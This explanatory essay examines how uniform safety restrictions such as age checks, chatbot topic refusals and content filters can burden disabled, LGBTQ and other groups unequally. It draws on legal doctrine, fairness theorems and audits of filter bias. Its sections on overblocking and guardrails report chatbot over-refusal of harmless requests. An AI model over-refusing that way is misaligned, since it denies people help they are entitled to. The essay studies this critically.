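# Who bears the cost when AI safety restrictions apply to everyone alike

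## How the same rule can cost people unequally

Safety rules for AI systems and online platforms usually come in one version. A chatbot declines the same subjects whoever is asking, and an age check applies to everyone. Such a *uniform restriction* can burden some people much more than others, even though it looks fair because it makes no exceptions. Disability organisations and digital-rights groups argue that the burden falls hardest on *marginalized users*, meaning people with less social power or access, such as disabled, LGBTQ, Indigenous or poor people, or people using a service in a language that is not their own. The opposing argument is that the same people are often most at risk from whatever the rule keeps out.

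Since December 2025 Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the large social media platforms, which now have to work out who is under 16. Their checks can also block people the age limit does not apply to. In May 2026 Children and Young People with Disability Australia (CYDA), the national body for this group, surveyed 118 people about the law. One respondent, a 21-year-old, complained in CYDA's *How Australia’s social media ban impacts children and young people with disability* that the law had only blocked "sites which I would otherwise be able to freely access". The 21-year-old did not mention in the published remark which check had failed, but face recognition was the most common barrier for respondents aged 16 to 25.

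### Three forms of restriction

An *age limit* closes all or part of a service to people below a set age. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed one for chatbots on 28 October 2026. From 1 January 2027, it makes a dozen "unsafe" features illegal when a companion chatbot interacts with someone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press).

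A chatbot makes a *topic refusal* when it declines to discuss a subject, or to go beyond a certain point in it. ChatGPT, for instance, limits depictions of self-harm and content promoting unhealthy dieting on accounts that probably belong to under-18s, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI introduces age prediction for ChatGPT safety controls*.

A *content filter* uses a word list or a classifier (a program that sorts text or images into categories) to remove or flag material, either in a running product or in a model's training data. Developers of language models commonly run one over web text and discard the pages it marks as sexual or abusive.

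These rules apply to many people. Eight in ten UK children and two-thirds of adults use AI chatbots, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), a study by Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

An age limit treats a 15-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, but it is uniform in that everyone has to pass the same test. Such tests are called *age assurance*, and the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age fact sheet* (2026) lists three kinds: verification using documents, estimation using features such as the face or voice, and inference using existing data such as a user's interests and networks. ChatGPT relies on inference. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals including how long an account has existed and what time of day its owner is active. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that a new prediction may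 move someone from the adult version to the teenage one until they verify their age.

New York's law covers minors and any user whose age the company has not checked, as Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes from the text of the bill. Adults who cannot or will not pass an age check therefore get the child's version, even though the title of such a rule mentions only minors.

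### Overblocking and underblocking

Any of these restrictions can fail in two ways. *Overblocking* means stopping harmless content or requests, or excluding eligible people. A chatbot's refusal of a harmless request is usually called *over-refusal*. *Underblocking* means letting through what the rule was meant to stop.

Face estimation makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Even the best software is off by nearly two years for teenagers, according to the Canadian law professor Geist (2026), in *Ofcom Did the Work Canada Plans to Skip*. Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve and average two years, and that a platform with a limit of 16 admits anybody whose estimated age is 16 or more. If 1,000 people aged exactly 15 and 1,000 aged exactly 17 try to get in, the result looks like this:

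| | Software lets them in | Software stops them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people aged 15 | 345 (underblocking) | 655 (correct) |
| 1,000 people aged 17 | 655 (correct) | 345 (overblocking) |

The *false rejection rate*, the share of people old enough whom the software wrongly judges too young, is 34.5% among these 17-year-olds.

A cautious platform can raise the pass mark. At an estimated age of 18, the software lets in only 115 of the 15-year-olds but now blocks 655 of the 17-year-olds. At 19, the figures are 55 and 788. Raising the mark reduces one error and increases the other, and lowering it does the reverse. Better software reduces both. With an average error of one year and the mark back at 16, each kind of mistake falls to 212.

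Regulators who worry most about underblocking accept this trade-off. The UK plans its own ban on under-16s from March 2027, and Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) examined how platforms could enforce it. Geist quotes its conclusion that the pass mark, or "challenge age", would probably have to be over 18 for a limit of 16. Based on the figures above, most 16- and 17-year-olds would then fail the face scan and need another way to get an account, although the law allows them one.

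Services limited to over-18s apply the same margin to adults. Under a "Challenge 25" rule, anyone who looks younger than 25 goes to a second check. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports an average error of 3.08 years from tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. If those errors also follow a bell curve, the rule sends nearly four in five 22-year-olds and about one in ten 30-year-olds to a second check.

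Some failures have nothing to do with the margin. The Strategist's *Technical challenges in Australia's under-16s social-media ban* describes facial age-estimation tools that judged 11-year-olds to be 30, while eligible 16-year-olds could not get in. An error of 19 years lies far outside any bell curve of ordinary errors, and no pass mark a platform would plausibly choose could keep out a child judged to be 30.

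Filters and chatbots have thresholds too, though users never see them. A classifier typically scores each piece of text for how likely it is to be harmful, and the operator picks the score at which blocking starts.

### Four routes to unequal cost

A threshold fixes roughly how many mistakes a system makes. Who suffers them, and how badly, depends on other things.

People differ in how much they need what a rule takes away. When a café stops handing out plastic straws, most customers hardly notice, but someone who cannot lift a cup can no longer drink there. Online contact may matter to some disabled young people in a similar way. People with Disability Australia's *Submission to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee* cites findings from the eSafety Commission, Australia's online safety regulator, that seven in ten young people with disability felt it was easier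 to be themselves online, against 59% of their peers. One in four made new friends or contacts online every week, against one in five Australian children overall. These gaps are moderate. Skye Kakoschke-Moore, CYDA's chief executive, made a stronger claim in CYDA's *Disabled young people unfairly locked out by Australia’s social media ban*, calling social media "a lifeline". Even when an age check correctly stops two 14-year-olds, it takes more from the one with fewer friends nearby.

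The system may also err more often on some people than on others. For example, a web form that requires surnames of at least three letters rejects people named Ng or Wu. The newsletter essay *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read* makes this complaint about age checks, arguing that their makers did not build them with disabled faces in mind. Only a trial can show whether the software does worse on a particular group, and by how much. One crude way to judge the size of a gap is the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

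What happens to people whom a system wrongly stops depends largely on whether they have a *fallback*, meaning a second way through, or a substitute elsewhere. If a shop stops taking cash, a customer with a bank card pays by card and a customer without a bank account leaves with nothing. In Britain the usual fallback for an age check is photo ID. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Ofcom's estimates that about 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have photo ID and about 90% have a bank account, which could support another kind of check. Even so, more than 100,000 teenagers with neither a passport nor a driving licence could lose access at first, according to Slashdot's *UK Social Media Ban May Lock Out More Than 100,000 Teens* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian. It is unclear from that count whether disabled or poor teenagers are overrepresented. However, People with Disability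 Australia argues that ID requirements weigh more on disabled people, because many official tools are inaccessible and exclude those who cannot produce a standard document such as a driver's licence.

A fallback can also recreate the problem it is meant to solve. ChatGPT uses behaviour to judge whether a user is a teenager, and an adult it misjudges can correct the mistake with a selfie. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, Persona, the company that does the checking, may sometimes ask for an official ID or a selfie video. This is a nuisance and some loss of privacy for most adults, but it may not help an adult who has no ID and whose face the software reads badly. Legislators can plan for such people. New York will require chatbot providers to offer several methods of checking age, at least one of which does not rely on government ID, according to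 LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

People's alternatives to the service vary just as much. Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy* gives the example of cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease. Doctors often advise people who have it not to meet one another because of the risk of cross-infection. Seeing friends in person instead is reasonable advice for most teenagers, but it is dangerous for those with cystic fibrosis whose friends also have it.

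The protection is also spread unequally. A smoking ban in pubs does more for the bar staff, who used to stand in the smoke all week, than for a customer who drops in on Fridays. New York's list of forbidden features includes encouraging self-harm, and a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night has more to gain from that prohibition than one who uses it for chemistry homework. The lonely teenager may also lose more if the rule makes the chatbot worse company. A filter trained mostly on English will tend to miss abuse in other languages, so speakers of those languages put up with its mistakes and receive little of its benefit. The European's opinion piece *Disabled people must not become an afterthought in Britain’s social media ban* compares social media with gambling and alcohol, from which societies do shield children, but argues that protection should not come at the expense of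 disabled people's participation.

Differences in error rates, in how much people value a service, and in how much of that value they can recover elsewhere multiply together. Suppose a system wrongly stops 5% of one group, whose members value the service at 10 units each and can recover nine-tenths of that elsewhere. Their average loss is 5% of 1 unit, or 0.05. Suppose it wrongly stops 10% of another group, whose members value the service at 20 units each and can recover only half. Their average loss is 10% of 10 units, or 1. The second group's error rate is only twice as high, but its average loss is 20 times as large, so comparing error rates alone would greatly understate the difference.

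### Subject and speaker

Public discussion often confuses two complaints about filters and chatbots. *Subject disparity* means that content about one group gets blocked more often than similar content about another. For example, a filter might block "my aunt married her girlfriend" but allow "my aunt married her boyfriend", no matter who types them. *Speaker disparity* means that people from one group get blocked more often than other people who make the same request. For example, a chatbot might answer a question in fluent English but decline the same question in a learner's English.

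A researcher tests for subject disparity by changing only the group that the text is about, and for speaker disparity by keeping the request the same and changing what the system can tell about the person making it. Evidence of one disparity is only weak evidence of the other, so a blocklist that includes the word "lesbian" does not show that a chatbot treats lesbian users differently.

Subject disparity can still hurt a group's members more because people tend to write about their own lives. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 10% of messages on LGBTQ subjects and 2% of all others. If 30% of LGBTQ users' messages and 3% of other users' messages are on those subjects, the filter wrongly blocks 4.4% of what LGBTQ users write and about 2.2% of what others write, even though it cannot tell who is LGBTQ. The size of the gap depends on how often each group writes about those subjects. Testing the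 filter does not measure this, so researchers would have to study what people actually write.

Age checks are simpler in this respect. They judge a person and not a text, so any disparity in them is a speaker disparity.

### Who pays and who gains

"Marginalized" is too broad a term for reporting findings, which should name the group studied. Even among disabled people, a face scan can have different effects. Someone with a facial difference may fail it. Someone who relies on a screen reader may be unable to complete it, even if the software would have accepted their face. Someone with cystic fibrosis may pass at once, and would be harmed only by a rule that closed the service altogether. Results for one of these groups are weak evidence about the others, and weaker still about Indigenous or poor users.

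The questions for any restriction are who it burdens, who benefits from it, and whether they are the same people. Australia's age limit includes both cases. The 21-year-old in CYDA's survey was burdened by a rule meant to protect somebody else, and the dispute there is about how much one person may fairly bear for another's safety. A disabled 14-year-old loses the account but also receives whatever protection comes from losing it. For that child, the question is whether the protection is worth the loss, and the answer may differ from the answer for most 14-year-olds.

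## Arguments for and against one rule for everyone

Critics and defenders of uniform restrictions both appeal to equality, but they mean different things by it. *Formal equality* means applying the same rule to everyone, while *substantive equality* means giving people in different circumstances a comparable chance, even if that requires treating them differently. A platform that requires a passport from every 16-year-old meets the formal standard but fails the substantive one if those without a passport have no other way to get access.

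### Disparate impact

The best-known legal case against neutral rules is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), which concerned a power station in North Carolina. Until 1965 Duke Power openly kept its Black workers in the Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. That year it dropped the policy but began requiring a high school diploma from anyone moving out of Labor. New recruits to the better departments also had to pass two aptitude tests. The requirements were the same for Black and white workers, but footnotes to the Supreme Court's decision show how differently they affected the two groups. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two, against 6% of Black candidates.

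The Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for workers who went back to finish high school. The Court reasoned that Black workers had long received an inferior education in segregated schools, so requiring a diploma extended that disadvantage to employment. Congress had forbidden practices that were "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and an employer whose requirement excluded one group more than another had to show that it related to the job. Duke Power had never studied whether its diploma requirement did, and white employees hired without diplomas before the requirement had continued to do the work well and win promotions.

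A neutral rule has what lawyers call a *disparate impact* when it harms one group more than others, whatever the intent behind it. Congress later wrote the test for this into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, a claimant must first identify a particular practice that causes the unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the claimant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

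The same steps can be applied to a safety rule by asking whether it prevents harm instead of whether it relates to the job. A critic would show that an age check excludes eligible disabled people more often than other eligible people, and the platform would show that the check protects children from harm. The critic could still win by proposing another check that protects children as well and excludes fewer eligible people. These steps would require a trial of the check, a study of the harm, and a comparison of methods, respectively. *Griggs* was an easy case at the second step because nobody could show that the diploma rule did any good. Safety rules usually have a plausible benefit, so the argument tends to move to the alternatives.

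### The four-fifths rule in numbers

The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 hiring guidelines. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which regulates discrimination at work in the US, generally treats a rate below 80% of the comparison group's as evidence of adverse impact. Only 12% of Black men had diplomas, compared with 34% of white men, so their rate was 35% of the white rate, far below the 80% threshold. For the tests, the Black rate was 10% of the white rate.

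The guidelines also allow for chance. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the women's hiring rate is only 60% of the men's, but a difference of two hires could easily be luck. With 10,000 applicants in each group and hiring rates of 90% and 80%, the ratio is 89%, which is above the 80% threshold, but luck could not plausibly explain the gap. The EEOC can count such a difference as adverse impact if it is large enough to matter in practice.

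The four-fifths rule can miss large disparities when applied to safety restrictions. Suppose an age check wrongly stops 2% of eligible people in one group and 10% in another. Their pass rates are 98% and 90%, a ratio of 92%, so the check meets the rule's 80% threshold even though it wrongly stops people in the second group five times as often. The rule suits hiring, where most applicants fail, but it is lenient towards a system that most people pass. The Australian government's trial of age checks nevertheless used it as a benchmark. The US employment guidelines that set out the rule also cover only race, sex and ethnic group, and expressly exclude age and disability.

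### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU

British and European lawyers call much the same idea *indirect discrimination*. Section 19 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 makes a practice unlawful if it applies to everyone but puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as disability or sexual orientation, at a particular disadvantage. The organisation responsible can defend it as "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". There is no fixed threshold. Protecting children would surely count as a legitimate aim, so a dispute about an age check would be about whether the check was proportionate.

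The Act covers services to the public, so it applies to platforms and chatbots far more clearly than US law does, although a claimant might first have to show that it binds a company based abroad. Poverty is not a protected characteristic. Under-18s cannot claim age discrimination by a service, but a disabled 17-year-old can claim disability discrimination. The Act also exempts what another statute requires, so a claimant would struggle to challenge a statutory age limit but could challenge a platform's decision to enforce it only with a face scan.

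EU directives forbid indirect discrimination in services on grounds of race, ethnic origin and sex, but cover disability, religion and sexual orientation only at work. If a filter blocked too many of a gay user's posts, the user would have to rely on national law. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems pose to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination.

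A Bulgarian case shows how the EU's Court of Justice treated a precaution against abuse that also affected people nobody suspected. To stop tampering, the electricity company CHEZ hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, out of everyone's reach, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that she could not read her own meter. In 2015 the EU court accepted that she could bring the claim and that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim. It told the Bulgarian court to examine whether other measures would have worked as well and whether the height was out of proportion to the problem.

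### The American retreat since 2025

The US federal government now rejects disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it policy to end such liability "to the maximum degree possible". That September the EEOC told its investigators to close every pending charge that relied on it, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Disparate Impact Liability* (2025). In December the Justice Department removed the concept from its rules for recipients of federal money, as Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* explains. The Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

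The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026 and declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. It says an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. The claimant must prove that the practice directly caused the gap and name an alternative that would work equally well. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, and the National Law Review gives November 2026 as the projected date for final action. Title VII remains in force because an agency cannot repeal a statute. State and local laws also remain, as HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) points out.

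Little of this law applies to a chatbot's refusals or a platform's age check, because it covers particular fields such as work, housing and credit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, tried to act beyond those fields in October 2022, when a majority of its commissioners brought a discrimination claim under their general power over unfair business practices. The agency abandoned that theory on 7 August 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. Disabled users may be able to use the Americans with Disabilities Act, but US courts have disagreed about whether it covers online-only businesses.

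The law clearly applies to AI that helps choose people for jobs. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that Title VII covers machine scoring of résumés just as it covers any other screening device. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it published *Title VII and AI* (2023), which explained how to assess such tools.

States may go further, but the FTC has objected to that too. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy on AI developers who alter a model's outputs to comply with state law (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, 2026). The FTC singles out Colorado's AI law, arguing that fear of disparate-impact liability may push companies to make outputs less accurate, and treats the law as pre-empted wherever it conflicts with federal law (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *FTC Proposes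 Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation*, 2026). The National Consumer Law Center replied that AI systems learn and reproduce harmful content unless developers keep correcting them (*Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*).

### Who decides on exceptions, and what they need to know

If a rule has exceptions, somebody has to decide who gets them, and that person may be biased. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than equivalent ones with Black-sounding names. A moderator who weighs each user's story could show a similar bias, and so could a chatbot that adjusts its answers to how trustworthy a user sounds.

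Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students in gifted education*, studied a large Florida school district that had relied on parents and teachers to nominate children for its gifted programme. When the district began testing all second graders without changing the standard for entry, the share of poor, Black and Hispanic children in the programme rose sharply, because adults had been overlooking children who qualified. This is good evidence that discretion can be worse than a uniform rule, but it concerns access to a benefit that the adults controlled. Researchers could test whether it holds for safety restrictions by giving identical cases to reviewers and to a fixed rule and comparing who gets through.

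Exceptions also require information about identity. To relax a filter for LGBTQ teenagers, a platform would have to know who they were, and a leak could expose them to hostile parents. A disabled adult may resent having to prove a disability to use a chatbot. A survey could give a first estimate of how many people would disclose such things and how many would rather put up with the restriction, and a pilot could give a better one.

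Attempts to measure unequal effects face the same difficulty. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the FTC complains that investigators who lack racial data guess people's race from surnames and addresses, a method critics fault for high error rates on minorities. For age checks and chatbots, though, researchers can recruit volunteers who report their own demographic details, so the platform doesn't need to learn anything about its ordinary users.

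The FTC's broader objection is that almost any rule affects some group differently. It cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and affected every group equally, and who has not had to pay. Defenders of disparate impact can accept this, since a gap only starts an inquiry, and a rule with a good justification survives it. The FTC answers that being able to justify a rule protects employers poorly in practice, and that they therefore balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits. Studies of hiring before and after changes in enforcement could test that claim, but they could not settle whether the law should treat people as individuals and never as members of a group, as Trump's order holds.

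### Cost and gaming

*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the cost of precise rules, which lawmakers work out in advance, with that of vague standards, which officials interpret case by case. Rules cost more to write and less to apply, so they cost less overall when the same situation comes up often. A platform that makes millions of decisions a day is an extreme example. However, Kaplow distinguished precision from simplicity. A detailed rule with written exceptions is still a rule, and the extra design work adds very little to the cost of each decision when there are millions of them.

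False claims are a stronger reason to have one rule for everyone. A country that bans social media for its 10,000 under-16s might exempt 300 who depend on it for contact with others who share their illness, without asking for proof. If only 5% of the other 9,700 lie, 485 people will get the exemption falsely, more than the 300 it was meant for. Requiring a doctor's letter would reduce the lying, but it would also exclude some of the 300, probably the poorer ones first. A pilot can measure how many people lie and how many eligible people give up.

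### The prevention argument

The best argument that a general rule can serve both people at high risk and everyone else comes from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. His paper *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) showed that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk, so doctors who treat only the high-risk group can miss most of the cases. The invented figures below apply this to a million teenagers at risk of a serious harm from using chatbots, with a safety rule that halves everyone's risk.

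| | Higher-risk teenagers | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Risk without the rule | 5% | 0.2% |
| Cases without the rule | 1,000 | 1,960 |
| Cases prevented | 500 | 980 |
| Teenagers restricted per case prevented | 40 | 1,000 |

A rule for the higher-risk group alone would not affect two-thirds of the cases, so a general rule prevents nearly three times as many. A higher-risk teenager also gains 25 times as much from the general rule as another teenager does. If the higher-risk teenagers are disproportionately disabled or LGBTQ, a uniform restriction most helps the people it may also burden most. Rose called the drawback the *prevention paradox*, meaning that a measure that does a population much good offers little to each person in it. Here, 999 of every 1,000 teenagers outside the higher-risk group are restricted without benefiting.

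Because each person gains so little, even a small risk of harm can cancel the benefit. If the rule seriously harmed one teenager in 500, perhaps by cutting off their only source of help, it would harm 2,000 and spare 1,480. For this reason, Rose wanted much stricter evidence of safety for measures that add something new to people's lives than for those that remove an unnatural exposure. Part of the disagreement is over whether a chatbot is an unnatural exposure or an ordinary source of company.

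The argument also assumes that the rule works equally well for everyone. Frohlich and Potvin (2008), in *The Inequality Paradox*, argued that population-wide measures can widen health gaps because better-off people take advantage of them sooner. McLaren, McIntyre and Kirkpatrick (2010) replied that this depends on the measure. People need resources of their own to follow advice to eat better, whereas a change to the food supply reaches everyone. A filter built into a chatbot resembles a change to the food supply, and an age limit that parents must help to enforce is closer to advice. Only studies that measure harm separately for each group, before and after a restriction, can show whether the people most at risk benefit.

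### A mathematical limit on equal treatment

A system that predicts imperfectly cannot be fair in every sense. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score used in US courts to predict reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. That was largely right, but so was the reply from the maker of COMPAS that a given score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending for both races.

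Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that when two groups differ in their *base rate*, meaning how common the predicted trait is, an imperfect score cannot be *calibrated* and also have the same error rates in both groups. A score is calibrated if, among people who receive the same score, the same proportion in each group turn out to have the trait.

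Suppose software infers users' ages from their behaviour. Of the users it labels "probably under 16", 80% are under 16, and of those it labels "probably 16 or over", 90% are 16 or over. These figures hold for both group A and group B, so the score is calibrated. The platform blocks everyone labelled "probably under 16". Group A has more young people than group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
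| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actually under 16 | 450 | 240 |
| Stopped by the software | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly stopped | 100 of 550 (18.2%) | 40 of 760 (5.3%) |
| Wrongly let in | 50 of 450 (11.1%) | 80 of 240 (33.3%) |

Eligible people in group A are more than three times as likely to be shut out. Under-16s in group A are also much better protected, if the restriction protects them at all.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, derived a formula that shows where the gap comes from. Let *p* be the share of a group who are under 16, *v* the share of stopped users who really are under 16, and *m* the share of under-16s whom the software misses. Then:

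false rejection rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but a different *p*, their false rejection rates must differ. The platform could equalise the rates only by letting *v* or *m* differ between the groups. To bring group A down to 5.3% with the same software, it would have to waive about 71 of every 100 stops in that group, which would let in 334 under-16s instead of 50.

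The theorem does not justify every gap. It does not apply where base rates are equal, and the conflict shrinks as predictions improve. It also has little bearing on a trial that compares only 17-year-olds with other 17-year-olds. If a face scan in such a trial fails more often on those with a facial difference, differing age profiles cannot be the reason. Finding out whether base rates differ in practice, and by how much, requires data on who uses a service. Which error to equalise is a judgement that depends on whether wrongly shutting someone out is worse than wrongly letting someone in.

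### One rule with extra help

Public health also offers a middle position. The Marmot Review, an inquiry into health inequality in England led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot, recommended in *Fair Society, Healthy Lives* (2010) universal action, but "with a scale and intensity that is proportionate to the level of disadvantage". Marmot called this *proportionate universalism*. Health in England worsens with each step down the social scale, so a programme for the poorest alone would miss most of the people whose health suffers, and identical help for everyone would leave the differences in health between social levels unchanged.

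For a safety restriction, this would mean keeping the same limit for everyone and spending more on the people it burdens most. A platform could pay staff to help users whose age checks fail, and a chatbot company could test its filters more heavily in languages where they make more mistakes. Some proposals go further and would give vetted users wider access. Britain's Equality Act already applies a version of this idea by requiring service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people and to plan for them in advance.

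Extra help can also loosen the mathematical limit, because the theorem concerns a single score and a second check adds information. If nine in ten wrongly stopped users in the example can show ID, the false rejection rates fall to 1.8% in group A and 0.5% in group B. If only six in ten can in group A, its rate falls only to 7.3%, so a fallback that is harder for one group to use leaves about half of the original gap.

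Some of the objections to exceptions also apply to the middle position. Help for a named group still requires people to prove that they belong to it. A platform can avoid this by offering the help to everyone, but that makes it easier to game. The middle position also costs money. The Florida school district combined universal testing with a lower pass mark for poor children and those learning English, a fair example of proportionate universalism. When its budget shrank after the 2008 recession, it stopped testing everyone, and the old disparities came back.

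## Controlled tests of content filters

Without involving users, researchers can test whether a content filter errs more on one group than on another. They run texts about each group through the filter and compare how often it flags them. The hard part is keeping the texts the same in every other respect.

The strictest design, the test for subject disparity, changes only the group that a text mentions. A looser design compares real texts about two groups. Real texts resemble the filter's actual inputs, but the two samples can differ in other ways. For example, if pornographic adverts mention one group more often, a filter for sexual content ought to flag that group's sample more often. Measuring overblocking or underblocking therefore requires first judging which texts are harmless.

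### How identity words become warning signs

A word list flags every text that contains a listed word, so a list of sexual terms flags sex education pages along with pornography.

A trained classifier learns a similar bias from its examples. Its developers train it on comments that people have labelled harmful or harmless, adjusting it until its scores match the labels. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 comments are harmful, and that "gay" appears in 100 comments, 60 of them harmful because people who post abuse use the word so often. A comment containing "gay" is harmful 60% of the time, against 9.5% for the rest. Raising the score whenever "gay" appears improves the match with the labels, but it also raises the score of "my gay neighbour fixed my bike". Dixon and colleagues (2018) identified this effect in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* and proposed artificial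 test sentences to detect it.

Real training data can be more lopsided than that. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) searched HateXplain, a collection of labelled social media posts, for neutral words such as "Muslim" or "gay", and found that 85% of the sentences containing one were labelled as hate.

The people who label training data add their own errors. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used tweet datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, they were less likely to call it offensive. In a 2022 study, Sap and other colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated African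 American English as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic. A classifier trained on those annotators' labels would block too many posts by Black users and miss too much of the abuse aimed at them.

### What filtering does to training data

Developers also filter the text and images that models learn from. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a collection of web pages that Google made to train a language model. Google had discarded every page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. Dodge's team estimated the dialect of each page and found that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only about 31% of the discarded pages that the team sampled were largely sexual.

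OpenAI found a similar problem with images in 2022, when it removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data of DALL-E 2, its image generator. The filter made the word "woman" 14% rarer in the captions, but "man" only 6% rarer. When OpenAI asked for pictures of a CEO, the model trained on the filtered data produced almost only men, a stronger skew than in the model trained on unfiltered data. OpenAI suggested that the source images may have sexualised women more often, or that the filter may have been biased. To compensate, it gave extra weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter had made rarer.

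Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that removing toxic text from the training data made a language model less likely to produce such text, but also reduced its performance on other tests. This loss may be larger for some kinds of text than for others. Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that several methods of making a model less toxic, including filtering, made it less useful on African American English and on text that mentions minority groups.

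Filters have multiplied since then. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 papers and technical reports and sorted the filters for harmful training data into eight kinds. Many developers now also run a *guardrail*, a language model that labels each prompt or reply safe or unsafe while a chatbot is in use. The older filters are going out of use. Perspective API, a Google scoring tool that many of the early audits studied, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. It will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

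### Transgender and cisgender mentions in web text

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of both generations together. The researchers used lists of terms and a name-recognition program to find sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin in 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then ran those sentences through four training-data filters and three guardrails. One of the filters was the Shutterstock list of sexual words, which was also used to filter C4. The table gives the percentage of each group's sentences that each system flagged.

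| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock (sexual word list) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase (slur list) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma (classifier) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT (classifier) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

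All three guardrails and the sexual word list flagged transgender mentions about one and a half to nearly two times as often as cisgender mentions. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men, but the gap was smaller. The slur list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, and the two classifiers flagged both at nearly the same rate, so the figures don't fully support Stranisci and colleagues' conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalized groups.

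The sample also weakens the result. Stranisci and colleagues describe these as rates among 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, and selecting sentences this way can itself produce a gap. If a sexual word list flagged 40 of 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 40 of 1,000 about cisgender people, it would treat the groups alike. But if a slur list flagged 10 other sentences in the transgender set and 40 others in the cisgender set, the sexual list's rate among flagged sentences would be 80% (40 of 50) for transgender mentions and 50% (40 of 80) for cisgender mentions. Those figures are close to the real ones in the table. The guardrails' rates could be distorted in the same way, because MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with the sexual word list far more than with any other filter.

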